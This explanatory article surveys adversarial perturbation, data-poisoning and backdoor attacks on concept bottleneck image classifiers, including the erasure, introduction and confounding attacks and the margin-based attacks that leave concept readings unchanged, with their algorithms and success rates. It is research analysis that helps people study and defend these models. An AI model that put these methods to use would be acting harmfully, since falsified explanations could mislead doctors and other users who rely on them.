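# Adversarial and backdoor attacks on concept bottleneck models

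## What is a concept bottleneck model, and where can it be attacked?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first predicts named concepts from the input, such as "hooked bill" or "bone spur", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. A doctor who wants to know why the model graded a knee X-ray as severe arthritis can read the concepts it used. An ordinary neural network predicts the class directly from the pixels, without a list of concepts to read.

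Around 2009, before concept bottleneck models had that name, researchers built classifiers for faces and animals on attributes that people had chosen, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design and showed that a modern network with a concept layer could match or come close to the accuracy of an unrestricted one. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, counts two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Much of the interest comes from medicine and other fields where people want to check a model's reasons before they act on its answer. Attacks on the concept layer matter in these fields because a doctor, for example, may act on the concepts as well as the final answer.

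### The two parts of the model

Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)), where x is the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph. The concept predictor g turns x into a vector of k numbers, one for each concept, and the label predictor f turns that vector into a class. Since f never receives x, the input can affect the predicted class only through those k numbers, which form the bottleneck. A developer can easily convert an existing network into such a model by resizing one layer to k neurons and adding a training term that ties each neuron to one concept. The label predictor is often very simple. For bird photographs, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the concept values for each species.

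For each concept, g outputs a concept score, usually between 0 and 1. Thresholding the score, usually at 0.5, gives a concept reading of "present" or "absent". People tend to look at the readings, but f computes with the scores.

A toy model with three concepts shows the arithmetic. Let c1 be the score for "red wing", c2 the score for "hooked bill" and c3 the score for "long tail". The label predictor computes

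s = 2c1 + 2c2 - c3 - 1.6

and the class is "hawk" if s is above 0 and "gull" otherwise. Suppose that g gives a photograph the scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.2). The readings are then red wing present, hooked bill present, long tail absent. The sum is s = 1.8 + 1.6 - 0.2 - 1.6 = 1.6, so the class is "hawk".

### Training

Each training example consists of an input x, a vector of concept labels c and a class label y. The concept loss measures how far g(x) is from c, summed over all the concepts, and the task loss measures how far f(g(x)) is from y.

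Sequential training uses them one after the other. It first fits g to minimise the concept loss, then keeps g fixed and fits f on g's outputs to minimise the task loss. Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising over all examples the sum

task loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ × concept loss(g(x), c)

where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. It sets the price of getting concepts wrong. As λ shrinks towards zero the concepts stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues settled on λ = 1 for X-rays and λ = 0.01 for birds. They also tried an independent variant, in which f learns from the true concept labels instead of g's outputs.

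The choice of training method matters for security because it determines whether the class labels influence g. They have no influence in sequential training, but in joint training the task loss also updates g, which can shift the concept scores in any direction that helps f, even one that has little to do with the concept's name. The scores can then carry information about the class beyond what the named concepts mean, which researchers call leakage. Leakage can also occur in sequential training, because a score of 0.6 can give f information that is lost when the score is read as "present".

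### The datasets

Experiments on attacking these models rely on a handful of image collections.

- CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, usually with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.
- OAI, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, holds 36,369 knee X-ray observations from 4,172 patients, with ten graded findings as concepts and a four-level severity grade as the target.
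- ConceptMNIST is a set of handwritten digits to which Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, attached 12 concepts: ten that name the digit itself, one for curved lines and one for straight lines.
- Animals with Attributes describes animals by 85 attributes such as "swims" and "eats meat"; Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, use it alongside CUB.
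- RIVAL-10 has about 26,000 images in ten everyday classes with 18 visual attributes, and serves as the counterpart to CUB for Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*.

The concept labels in these datasets differ, so the same attack can mean different things on each. In ConceptMNIST, ten of the twelve concepts restate the answer, so an output of "4" visibly contradicts the concept "is a 4" if that concept is marked absent. For CUB, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same labels. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them. In OAI, two knees with the same grade can have different findings, so a false bone spur next to a correct grade looks ordinary.

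### Concept accuracy and task accuracy

The model's two outputs have separate accuracies. Task accuracy is how often the predicted class is right (or, for a graded target, how close the prediction is), and concept accuracy is the same measure for the concepts. Models with similar concept accuracy can differ in task accuracy. On CUB, Koh and colleagues found that the sequential and joint models both had a concept error of about 3%, but the sequential model misclassified 24.3% of test photographs and the joint model 19.9%. An ordinary network misclassified 17.5%. On the X-rays, both bottleneck models predicted the grade slightly better than the ordinary network.

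A concept error of 3% is less impressive than it sounds. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent concept labels on CUB at roughly 1 to 9, so a model that always predicted "absent" would be right about nine times in ten. All these figures also come from unaltered test images, so they don't measure how g performs on images chosen to make it fail.

### Intervention

The concept layer lets a user correct the model while it is in use. If a concept score is wrong, the user overwrites it and f recomputes the class, with no retraining. Suppose a birdwatcher sees that the wing in the toy example is brown and sets "red wing" to 0. The sum becomes 0 + 1.6 - 0.2 - 1.6 = -0.2, and the answer changes from "hawk" to "gull". Knab and colleagues describe a living room that a model labels "bedroom" because it has wrongly detected a bed. Setting "bed" to 0 corrects the label.

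Koh and colleagues simulated this on the X-rays by replacing predicted concepts with the radiologists' values. Correcting just two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a joint model trained on the X-rays with λ as low as 0.01, putting in the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse, because the label predictor had learned to work with numbers that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

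On CUB, f receives logits by default, which are the raw numbers from which the 0-to-1 scores are computed. A logit has no natural value for "definitely present", so to intervene, Koh and colleagues overwrote it with a very high or very low value from the training data. When they fed f the 0-to-1 scores instead, intervention worked better, but the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

Intervention depends on someone noticing that a predicted concept is wrong. It was designed to correct unintended errors, but an attacker can try to cause wrong predictions that look correct to the person checking them.

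### Perturbations, poisoning and backdoors

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model make a mistake. The perturbation budget limits the size of the change. Most work on images applies this limit to each pixel separately. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.01, every pixel may change by up to 0.01. With a small enough budget, the altered image looks the same as the original to a person.

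The usual way to find such a change is projected gradient descent, which Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, use as their main attack. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute the loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each pixel, which shows whether making that pixel brighter would raise or lower the loss.
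3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has left the budget back to its limit, and start again.

In symbols, one round replaces x with Π(x + α × sign(∇L)), where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Π pulls the result back as in step 4. The attack uses the gradient much as ordinary training does, but it adjusts the image to raise the loss instead of adjusting the model to lower it.

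Step 2 requires white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters. In a concept bottleneck model, the calculation runs backwards through f and then through g. In the toy model, a pixel change that raises the red-wing score by 0.1 raises s by 0.2, and the attacker can work out which pixels have this effect. The attacker can build the loss in step 1 from the class, the concept scores or both, with little change to the rest of the procedure. Sinha and colleagues, for example, use a loss with one term for the concepts they want to alter and another for the class they want to keep.

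In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of the training data, and the developer unknowingly trains a faulty model on it. An attacker can use poisoning to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model predict the attacker's chosen class whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears. The model works normally on inputs without the trigger. The trigger in a conventional image backdoor is something in the image, while in a concept-level backdoor it is a fixed pattern of concepts, which the model learns from poisoned concept labels.

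Both families of attack are well known outside research on concept bottlenecks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists evasion (altering inputs at test time) and poisoning, along with attacks on privacy, among the most widely studied attacks on machine learning. A concept bottleneck adds a readable middle layer, with its own labels, that an attacker can target.

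### Three points of attack

To attack **the image at test time**, the attacker must control the image or some step between the camera and the model, and must keep the perturbation small if a person will look at the image. Projected gradient descent also requires white-box knowledge of g, and of f if the attacker cares about the predicted class. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data. However, the perturbation can affect the model's output only through g, and concepts that depend on the same pixels may be hard to change separately.

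An attacker can skip the image and change the **concept vector**, the numbers between g and f. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) calculates the smallest change that moves a concept vector into another class. If f is linear, an exact formula gives this change using only f's weights and the vector. The algorithm changes concept values directly, although the abstract describes perturbations to pixels. The formula doesn't keep the values between 0 and 1, and there may be no photograph for which g would produce the altered vector.

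These attacks are mostly laboratory tests. Lai and colleagues point out that a deployed model receives only images, and they edit concept vectors to measure the weakness of f separately from g. They treat the result as an upper bound on what an attack through the image could achieve. An intruder who could change the concept vector of a running system could probably change its answer directly, and would have little need for a subtle attack on the concepts. The intervention interface is a more realistic point of attack, since anyone with permission to correct concepts can also falsify them.

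Some tests fall between the two. Zhang and colleagues change concepts inside an image generator, which then produces the altered image, so their classifiers still receive an image. Such a change can be plainly visible, because the bird in the image may have a different wing.

An attacker can target the training labels. Lai and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the training data and alter a small share of it, from 2% to 10% in their main experiments. For each chosen example, the attacker rewrites some of the concept labels and replaces the class label with the target class, but does not change the image. The attacker does not need to control the architecture, the settings or the training run. Access is plausible because concept labels often come from public checklists or crowd workers. Koh and colleagues report that each raw label in CUB came from a single crowd worker who was not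 a bird expert.

A complete concept-level backdoor needs some control over both the labels before training and the input afterwards. After poisoning the labels, the attacker still has to make the trigger appear in the concept vector when the model is in use, and can only do this through an image.

### What the attacker wants

Some attacks aim to falsify the explanation by changing the predicted concepts while keeping the predicted class the same. Sinha and colleagues describe an X-ray whose score for bone spurs on the upper bone rises sharply while its severity grade stays the same. A doctor who trusts the concept layer might prescribe drugs or even surgery for a growth that does not exist. This category also includes erasure attacks, which make the model predict that concepts are absent when they are present.

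An attacker can also have the opposite aim, which is to make the model's answer false while leaving its explanation unchanged. In the experiment in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024), an attack succeeds only if it changes the predicted class but not the concept predictions. An attack can do this by changing concept scores without changing how they are read, since 0.9 and 0.6 both read as "present" but contribute differently to the sum in f.

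An attacker may also want both the concepts and the final prediction to be wrong. Sridhar imagines a hawk being classified as a crane because the attack changed "curved beak" to "straight beak", and a malignant skin lesion being classified as benign because the attack suppressed the concept "irregular border". The explanation then agrees with the wrong prediction, so comparing the two would not reveal the error, and the user would have to check the image.

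These aims lead to different measures, although papers tend to call all of them a success rate. For erasure attacks, Sinha and colleagues report the percentage of targeted concepts that they flip. Lai and colleagues report the share of examples from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is in place. Neither rate measures the chance that an attacker would deceive a person who reads both the concepts and the answer.

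## How can an attacker change the concepts while the answer stays the same?

A label predictor assigns the same class to many different concept vectors, so an attacker can look for a slightly altered image that g maps to a different concept vector within the same class. Sinha and colleagues presented three such attacks in a 2023 AAAI paper, and most of what researchers know about the attacks' success rates comes from that paper.

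### Erasure, introduction and confounding

An erasure attack makes the model predict that a present concept is absent. An introduction attack does the reverse, and a confounding attack does both at once to chosen sets of concepts. In the toy model, erasure could remove the hooked bill from the predicted concepts, introduction could add the long tail, and confounding could do both, while the model still predicts "hawk".

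Sinha and colleagues write all three attacks as one optimisation problem. Let x be the original image, δ the perturbation, ε the budget and γ the threshold for a reading. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the number of targeted concepts whose reading changes. To erase concept j, the attacker must bring its score g_j(x + δ) below γ. To introduce it, the attacker must raise the score to γ or higher. The perturbation must also meet three conditions:

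- f(g(x + δ)) gives the same class as f(g(x)).
- No pixel changes by more than ε.
- Every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image.

An ordinary adversarial attack keeps the last two conditions and tries to break the first.

### Why many concept vectors share a class

The toy model outputs "hawk" whenever s = 2c1 + 2c2 - c3 - 1.6 is above 0. Four concept vectors show how much an attacker can change the concepts without changing the answer.

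| Concept vector | Concepts read as present | s | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.8, 0.2), the original | red wing, hooked bill | 1.6 | hawk |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) | red wing | 0.2 | hawk |
| (0.9, 0.45, 0.55) | red wing, long tail | 0.55 | hawk |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.9) | red wing, long tail | -0.5 | gull |

The second vector erases the bill. The third is a successful confounding attack because it flips two readings without changing the class. The fourth has the same readings as the third, but its values shift far enough to change the class.

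The original photograph has a margin of 1.6, and erasing the bill reduces it by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Other changes don't reduce the margin at all. If the attacker lowers the bill score by 0.1 and the tail score by 0.2, the two effects cancel and s stays at 1.6. With only three concepts, the attacker soon runs out of such changes, because this one already brings the tail score to 0. A model with more concepts gives the attacker more scores to combine so that their effects cancel.

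Suppose that a model has ten concepts and one linear severity score with weights w1 to w10. A change d in the concept vector leaves the score exactly where it was if

w1d1 + w2d2 + ... + w10d10 = 0.

Keeping the score fixed gives one equation in ten unknowns, so the concepts can move in nine independent directions without changing the score. The knee X-ray models have this structure, with ten findings and one severity grade, but their label predictor is a three-layer network, so each finding's weight depends on the current values of the findings. The nine directions therefore hold only for small steps, and an attacker has to recalculate them after each one. An attack that recomputes the gradient at every step does this automatically.

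The bird models have 200 class scores instead of one, and there may be no direction that leaves all 200 unchanged. The attacker doesn't need one, because the class depends only on which score is highest. If the model's original class is y, and f is linear with weights w and offsets b, the class stays the same as long as

(w_y - w_k) · c + b_y - b_k > 0

for each of the 199 other classes k. These inequalities mark out a region of concept space, and the attacker can move anywhere inside it. The regions have to be large in some sense: 112 yes-or-no concepts allow about 5 × 10^33 patterns of readings, and f assigns one of 200 species to every pattern, including the vast majority that fit no real bird.

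Sridhar studied attackers who want to leave the region, but the result also helps attackers who want to stay in it. For an undefended bird model with 15 species and 312 concepts, Sridhar puts the length of the smallest class-changing move at 0.46. Lowering one concept's score from 0.9 to 0.49 is a move of length 0.41, so from a concept vector with a margin of 0.46, an attacker could erase any one concept scored at 0.9 without changing the class.

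An experiment by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this. They altered generated bird images at random and compared the number of concepts that changed with how often the class changed. The number of changed concepts did not fully explain the class changes, which more closely tracked the size of the change in the classifier's own concept scores. They attribute this to the label predictor, which relies mainly on the concepts relevant to its task and is fairly insensitive to the rest. The evidence is indirect because the perturbations were not designed to deceive the model and the concept layer was added to an existing network.

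The geometry shows that suitable concept vectors exist, but the attacker still needs an image that produces one. For a small perturbation, the change in score j is roughly the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times the slope of g_j for that pixel. If the attacker changes every pixel by the full budget ε in the most useful direction, the score changes by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which can be large even when each slope is tiny. For a handwritten digit image with 784 pixels, an average absolute slope of 0.01 and a budget of 0.1, the score could move by about 0.78, enough to take it from 0.9 to 0.12.

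To keep the class the same, the attacker has to use some pixels to keep s up through other concepts, which leaves fewer pixels for lowering the target concept. The attack fails if changing the pixels that lower the target also lowers s and no other change can offset the drop.

### The search for a perturbation

The number of changed readings is a poor guide for a gradient method. Lowering a score from 0.80 to 0.79 changes no reading, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. Sinha and colleagues therefore optimise a smooth loss with two weighted terms. Written so that the attacker wants it to be low, the loss is

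L = α × (distance of the targeted scores from their goals) + β × (task loss for the original class).

The goal is 0 for a concept the attacker wants to erase and 1 for a concept the attacker wants to introduce. The second term of the loss L grows as the model's prediction moves towards a different class. The attacker runs projected gradient descent on L, moving every pixel in the direction that lowers the loss. The search stops when the targeted concept readings have changed and the class is still the same, or when the steps run out.

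In the toy model, suppose the attacker wants to erase the bill and the task loss is the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(-s)). At the start, s is 1.6 and the slope of the task loss is only about 0.17, so the concept term dominates and the bill score falls. By the time s has dropped to 0.2, the slope has risen to 0.45, so the class term has almost three times its initial influence. More of the pixels then change in ways that raise the red-wing score or lower the tail score, which compensates for the lower bill score.

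The attacker has to choose α and β carefully. If β is too small, the class changes before the bill score falls below 0.5, and if β is too large, the score never falls that low. The loss discourages a change of class but doesn't prevent one, so the attacker has to check the class separately before stopping.

In the extended version of the paper by Sinha and colleagues, the erasure algorithm has a sign error and would raise the score that it should lower. Anyone reproducing the attack should therefore work from its stated aim rather than the printed pseudocode.

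### How often the attacks succeeded

Sinha and colleagues drew 500 test images at random from each of three datasets and averaged the results over three random seeds. For erasure, they targeted each concept present in an image, one at a time. On ConceptMNIST and CUB, they counted an erasure as successful if the concept's score ended below 0.5. The findings in the OAI X-rays are graded, so there they counted any change of more than 2 in the concept's value. "Erasure" is a loose name for this, since the value could rise or fall.

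For comparison, they ran a standard adversarial attack on the joint model, without using the concept scores in its loss.

| Measure | Dataset | Standard attack, joint model | Concept attack, joint model | Concept attack, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted concepts erased | ConceptMNIST | 4% | 67% | 44% |
| | CUB | 1% | 66% | 56% |
| | OAI | 0% | 62% | 54% |
| New concepts, relative to the original number | ConceptMNIST | 53% | 114% | 71% |
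| | CUB | 8% | 33% | 30% |
| Jaccard similarity after confounding | ConceptMNIST | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| | CUB | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The erasure results are the clearest. Attacks aimed at a particular concept usually removed it from a joint model, while the standard attack almost never did, so erasure is not a side effect of just any adversarial noise.

The introduction figures are the number of new concepts as a percentage of the concepts present at the start. A digit in ConceptMNIST has only two or three present concepts (its identity and one or two types of line), so 114% means roughly two or three false ones. On CUB, about 11 of the 112 concepts are present in a typical photograph, so 33% means about four new concepts out of the roughly 100 that were absent.

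The standard attack also had a 53% introduction rate on ConceptMNIST. This is unsurprising because ten of the twelve concepts name a digit, so pushing a 4 towards the class "9" tends to raise the concept "is a 9" too. After the introduction attacks, between 92% and 97% of the original concepts were still present in the joint and sequential models.

Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two sets. It divides the number of concepts present both before and after the attack by the number present at either time, so 1 means identical sets and 0 means no overlap. In the toy model, the change from red wing and hooked bill to red wing and long tail gives 1/3. The confounding attack on the joint model on CUB gave 0.20, the same value as two sets of equal size with a third of their members in common, so it replaced most of the explanation. Even the standard attack lowered the similarity to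 0.51, so part of the disruption doesn't depend on targeting the concepts.

On the X-rays, where Jaccard similarity does not apply, confounding changed the concept values by an average of 0.57 in the joint model and 1.06 in the sequential model. The standard attack changed them by 0.21. These changes are much smaller than the change of 2 that counted as a success for erasure. Changing all ten findings at once without changing the grade appears to be much harder than changing one of them.

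### Which images the rates describe

Sinha and colleagues skipped every image the model misclassified. They also skipped images with a concept accuracy of 60% or less or, for the X-rays, a typical concept error of 0.6 or more.

The second rule can have excluded very little on CUB, because a model that predicted every concept to be absent would score about 90%. The first rule matters more. If photographs were skipped after the random draw, it would leave about 400 of 500 for a joint model and about 380 for a sequential one, given the species error rates that Koh and colleagues reported. The two models would then have been tested on partly different photographs.

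Filtering for correctly classified images suits the threat, which is a false explanation attached to a correct answer, but it could raise or lower the rates. These images tend to lie further from the class boundary, which gives an attacker more room to change the concepts without changing the answer. But their concept scores may also be further from 0.5 and so harder to flip. The 66% rate may therefore not hold for all bird photographs.

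The 66% is also a share of concepts, not of images. An attacker who doesn't care which concept disappears can pick the easiest one to erase in each image, so the share of images with at least one erasable concept is probably higher.

### Joint and sequential training

The joint models lost more concepts to erasure than the sequential models on all three datasets. Sinha and colleagues expected this because the class labels influence the concept predictor g in joint training. They argue that this makes the concepts more likely to have spurious correlations with the prediction, and therefore easier to attack. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities*, a paper on whether concept predictors use the right part of an image, likewise cites these attacks as a way of exploiting leakage.

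The gap is clear only on the digits, at 67% (± 5) against 44% (± 4). On CUB the figures are 66% (± 7) and 56% (± 4), so the ranges overlap, and on the X-rays they just touch. Three seeds are too few to settle differences of that size. In the confounding attack on the X-rays, the direction was reversed, and the sequential model's concepts moved almost twice as far as the joint model's.

Leakage could help or hinder this attacker. If g responds to image features that have little to do with the named concept, the attacker has more ways to shift the score. But if the score also carries extra information about the class, shifting it is more likely to change the predicted class, which the attacker has to avoid. One could test this directly by training joint models that differ only in λ, the weight on the concept loss, and running the same attack on each. Joint and sequential models differ in too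 many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the cause.

### The size of the perturbations

The success rates mean little without the budget, and the paper's account of its budget is hard to follow. For CUB, Sinha and colleagues give a budget of 0.2 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, which is 51 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. They say they consulted two public robustness benchmarks when choosing their settings, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs. The CUB budget is more than six times the 8 levels that the photograph benchmark allows, which has become the customary budget for colour images.

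With the printed settings, erasure can't use up that budget. The settings specify 1,000 steps of 0.0001 each, so a pixel can move at most 0.1 from its original value, or about 25 levels, which is still three times the customary limit. Raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.4 would therefore change nothing, yet the extended version reports that erasure succeeds more often at 0.4. The appendix also lists budgets of "30" and "10", which can't refer to pixels between 0 and 1. At least some of the printed settings must differ from the ones that produced the results.

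The 66% on CUB is therefore good evidence that an attacker with a large budget can erase most of the targeted concepts. It doesn't show how often the attack would work within 8 levels, where a person would be unlikely to see the change. Sinha and colleagues warn that images start to look altered as the budget grows.

### A false finding in a knee X-ray

In the knee X-ray that Sinha and colleagues use to illustrate the harm, the false finding is "osteophytes femur lateral", or bone spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone. If f gives bone spurs any weight, a large false increase in their score raises the predicted severity grade. To keep the grade the same, the attacker has to offset this increase, for example by slightly lowering the scores for several other findings, such as joint narrowing. The list of findings may therefore contain other small errors as well.

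The image shows a finding appearing, so it is really an example of introduction. Sinha and colleagues didn't run their introduction attack on the X-rays, because they treated all ten findings as relevant to every knee. The closest measurement is the 62% erasure rate for the joint model, which counts large changes in both directions. They chose the threshold of 2 because they believed a change of that size could alter a diagnosis. They inferred the medical harm, which depends on whether a doctor would notice that the finding doesn't match the X-ray.

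### Evidence from other attacks

Before the attacks on concept bottleneck models, *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) attacked a self-explaining network, a related design that learns concepts without concept labels. With a budget of 0.3, the attack altered a handwritten 9 so that its concepts resembled those of a 2, although the original and altered images looked alike. An altered image's concepts were often closer to those of another digit than the concepts of two ordinary images of the same digit are to each other.

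There has been little follow-up work on concept bottleneck models. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe the 2023 paper, which they co-wrote, as the first to attack these models through the input. The later work they list on input perturbations includes only a way to measure vulnerability and a method to limit attacks. Neither repeats the three attacks with a smaller budget.

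The closest later test comes from zero-shot learning, in which a model recognises classes it never saw in training. The model predicts a list of attributes from the image and picks the class whose known attributes match best, so it also uses named concepts to choose its answer. Peng, Ye and colleagues attacked three of these models on animals, birds and scenes (*Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, 2025). One version of their attack tried to make the concept predictions as wrong as possible, and another tried to do this without changing the predicted class.

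The attack changed the concepts much less when it had to keep the class the same. For the ReZSL model, tested on bird species not seen in training, the mean squared error of the concepts was 0.0036 on clean images. Ten steps of the unrestricted attack raised it to 0.0107, while ten steps of the class-preserving attack raised it only to 0.0054. Across all three models and datasets, the class-preserving attack added between 14% and 44% as much error on unseen classes as the unrestricted one. Running the class-preserving attack for ten steps instead of five made almost no difference.

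Peng and colleagues conclude that keeping the class the same limits how far the concepts can move. That is probably part of the explanation, but the search method may also contribute. A search that rejects any step across the class boundary can get stuck there, while one with a separate class term, like that of Sinha and colleagues, can keep moving along the boundary.

The two sets of results are compatible. An average over 312 bird attributes can stay low even when a few of them change completely, and Sinha and colleagues counted such changes to single concepts. Peng and colleagues also show examples in which faint noise changes individual concepts drastically although the class stays the same. They list their results by the number of steps and give no limit in pixel values, so we can't tell from their experiments how the erasure rates would change under a stricter limit.

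## How can an attacker change the answer while the concepts still read the same?

People look at the readings, but f computes the class from the exact scores, so an attacker can change the class without changing any reading. This is the reverse of an erasure attack. Some models also give f information that isn't among the concepts, and an attacker can change the class by altering that information.

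### How much the scores can move

Suppose g gives a photograph the scores (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) in the toy model. The readings are red wing present, hooked bill present and long tail absent. Then s = 1.2 + 1.2 - 0.4 - 1.6 = 0.4, so the class is "hawk". If an attacker moves the scores to (0.51, 0.51, 0.445), all three readings stay the same, but s falls to -0.005 and the class becomes "gull".

A reading only tells the user which half of the range a score is in. The attacker can move each score anywhere within its half, so in concept space the attack is possible whenever a class boundary crosses the region that the readings allow. If f is linear, anyone who knows its weights can check this by setting every score to the end of its half that is worst for the current class and computing the sum. For the readings above, the worst case for "hawk" is a score of 0.5 for the wing and the bill and just under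 0.5 for the tail, which brings s almost down to -0.1.

The toy model has eight possible sets of readings, and only one guarantees the class. If the wing and the bill are absent and the tail is present, s is always below -0.1 and the model always predicts a gull. Each of the other seven sets can produce either class. For a model with 200 species, the same check compares the current class with each of the 199 others.

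### The shortest move to another class

How far the scores have to move depends on the margin between the current class y and a rival class k. For a linear f, this is the quantity that must stay above 0 for the class to stay the same:

m = (w_y - w_k) · c + b_y - b_k.

A change d in the concept vector changes the margin by (w_y - w_k) · d. For a given length of d, the margin falls fastest if d points in exactly the opposite direction to w_y - w_k, and it then falls by the length of d times the length of w_y - w_k. The shortest change that brings the margin to zero therefore has length

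m / ‖w_y - w_k‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The attacker calculates this for every rival class and takes the smallest result. Any slightly longer step in that direction changes the class.

In the toy model, the weights (2, 2, -1) have length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so the scores (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) are 0.4 / 3 = 0.133 from the boundary. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.511, 0.511, 0.444), and moving the scores just past it changes the class without changing any concept reading.

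The shortest path to the boundary can also flip a reading. The earlier photograph, with scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.2), is 0.533 from the boundary, but the shortest path crosses it at (0.544, 0.444, 0.378), where the bill reads as absent. An attacker who wants to keep the readings the same can instead go to (0.5, 0.5, 0.41), which is only slightly farther, at 0.54.

Sridhar uses the margin formula to define an attackability score, which is 1 divided by the length of the smallest class-changing move, with a tiny constant added to the length to avoid division by zero. A high score means the concept vector is close to a class boundary. The two toy vectors have attackability scores of about 7.5 and 1.9.

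For the undefended bird model, Sridhar reports a smallest move of 0.46, which corresponds to an average attackability of 2.196. If a move of that length were spread evenly over the model's 312 concepts, it would change each score by 0.46 / √312, or about 0.026, so only scores between roughly 0.474 and 0.526 could cross the 0.5 threshold. The actual shortest move changes each score in proportion to the difference between the two species' weights for that concept, so the concepts that best separate the species change most.

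The 0.46 figure is rough. In Sridhar's results, the length is always the reciprocal of the average attackability, so the length appears to be a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the most vulnerable images than an ordinary average. Elsewhere, the paper gives the standard model an attackability of 3.8, which would correspond to a length of about 0.26.

Sridhar's algorithm also includes a second formula for reaching a chosen class. It makes that class score higher than every other class by the same tiny amount. An attacker doesn't need the other classes to score equally, so this formula can overestimate the length of the smallest move.

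This calculation is in concept space, so there may be no change to the image that produces the move. Sridhar proves a lower bound on the pixel change required. If g can change its output by at most L times the change in its input, a concept change of length 0.46 requires a pixel change of length at least 0.46 / L. The bound doesn't show that a pixel change of that size, or of any size, would be enough.

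Sridhar also shows two altered photographs that the undefended model misclassifies. In one, a perturbation to the tail with a budget of 0.1 makes the model classify a black-footed albatross as a least auklet. Sridhar doesn't report whether the concept readings stayed the same.

### An attack through the image

Tobias Opsahl and Vegard Antun tested this directly in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*. Their adversarial concept attack starts from a correctly classified image and looks for a perturbation that changes the predicted class but none of the concept readings. The loss is the ordinary classification loss, cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability. Unlike the loss that Sinha and colleagues use for erasure, it has no term for the concepts. The attack protects the readings in a separate step of each round:

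1. Compute the concept readings. If any of them has changed, stop and count the attack as a failure.
2. Compute the class. If it has changed, stop and count the attack as a success.
3. Find the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the classification loss, as in projected gradient descent.
4. Find the concepts whose scores are close to the threshold. If a pixel's planned step would push one of these scores closer to flipping, reverse the step and make it smaller. If this applies to every pixel, stop and count a failure.
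5. Move the pixels, pull them back inside the budget and start again, up to a maximum number of rounds.

In the settings that worked best, a concept counted as close to the threshold if its logit was between -0.1 and 0.1 (a score between about 0.475 and 0.525). A reversed step was a tenth of the normal size.

The toy photograph with scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) shows what step 4 adds. If the attacker can move the three scores freely and follows the shortest path, the bill score reaches 0.5 first, when s is still 0.25. An ordinary attack would keep lowering the bill score and flip the bill to "absent". The adversarial concept attack holds the bill score near the threshold while it keeps lowering the wing score and raising the tail score, until the model classifies the bird as a gull.

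Opsahl and Antun tried the attack on CUB and on two versions of ConceptShapes, a synthetic dataset they created. Each ConceptShapes image contains two shapes, and the class is the pair, such as "triangle-rectangle". The concepts describe other features, such as the size of the shapes, the colour of their outlines and whether they have stripes. Each class has its own typical concepts, which appear with an adjustable probability, set to 0.98 in the main experiments.

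They attacked only pure bottleneck models, in which f receives only the concept scores. For CUB they used the features of a frozen, pre-trained network, and for ConceptShapes they trained a small network from scratch. They chose the attack's settings using 200 training images, then attacked every test image that the model classified correctly. The table shows the percentage of these images for which the predicted class changed while every concept reading stayed the same.

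| Dataset | Adversarial concept attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| ConceptShapes, 10 classes and 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| ConceptShapes, 21 classes and 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Protecting the readings made a large difference on CUB but added only about four percentage points on ConceptShapes. A plausible reason is that an ordinary attack could accidentally flip many readings in the CUB model, which has 112 concepts, but few in the ConceptShapes model, which has five. The comparison is incomplete, though, because Opsahl and Antun don't say whether projected gradient descent stopped as soon as the class changed. If it kept going, it would have flipped more readings than necessary.

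The CUB perturbations were small. The stated budget of 1 doesn't limit pixels that range from 0 to 1, but with 300 steps of 0.000075, a pixel can move by at most 0.0225, or about 6 levels on the scale of 0 to 255. The customary limit is 8 levels, and the erasure attack on CUB allowed 25. On ConceptShapes, 800 steps of 0.001 would allow a change of 0.8, so the settings there don't guarantee that an altered image looks like the original.

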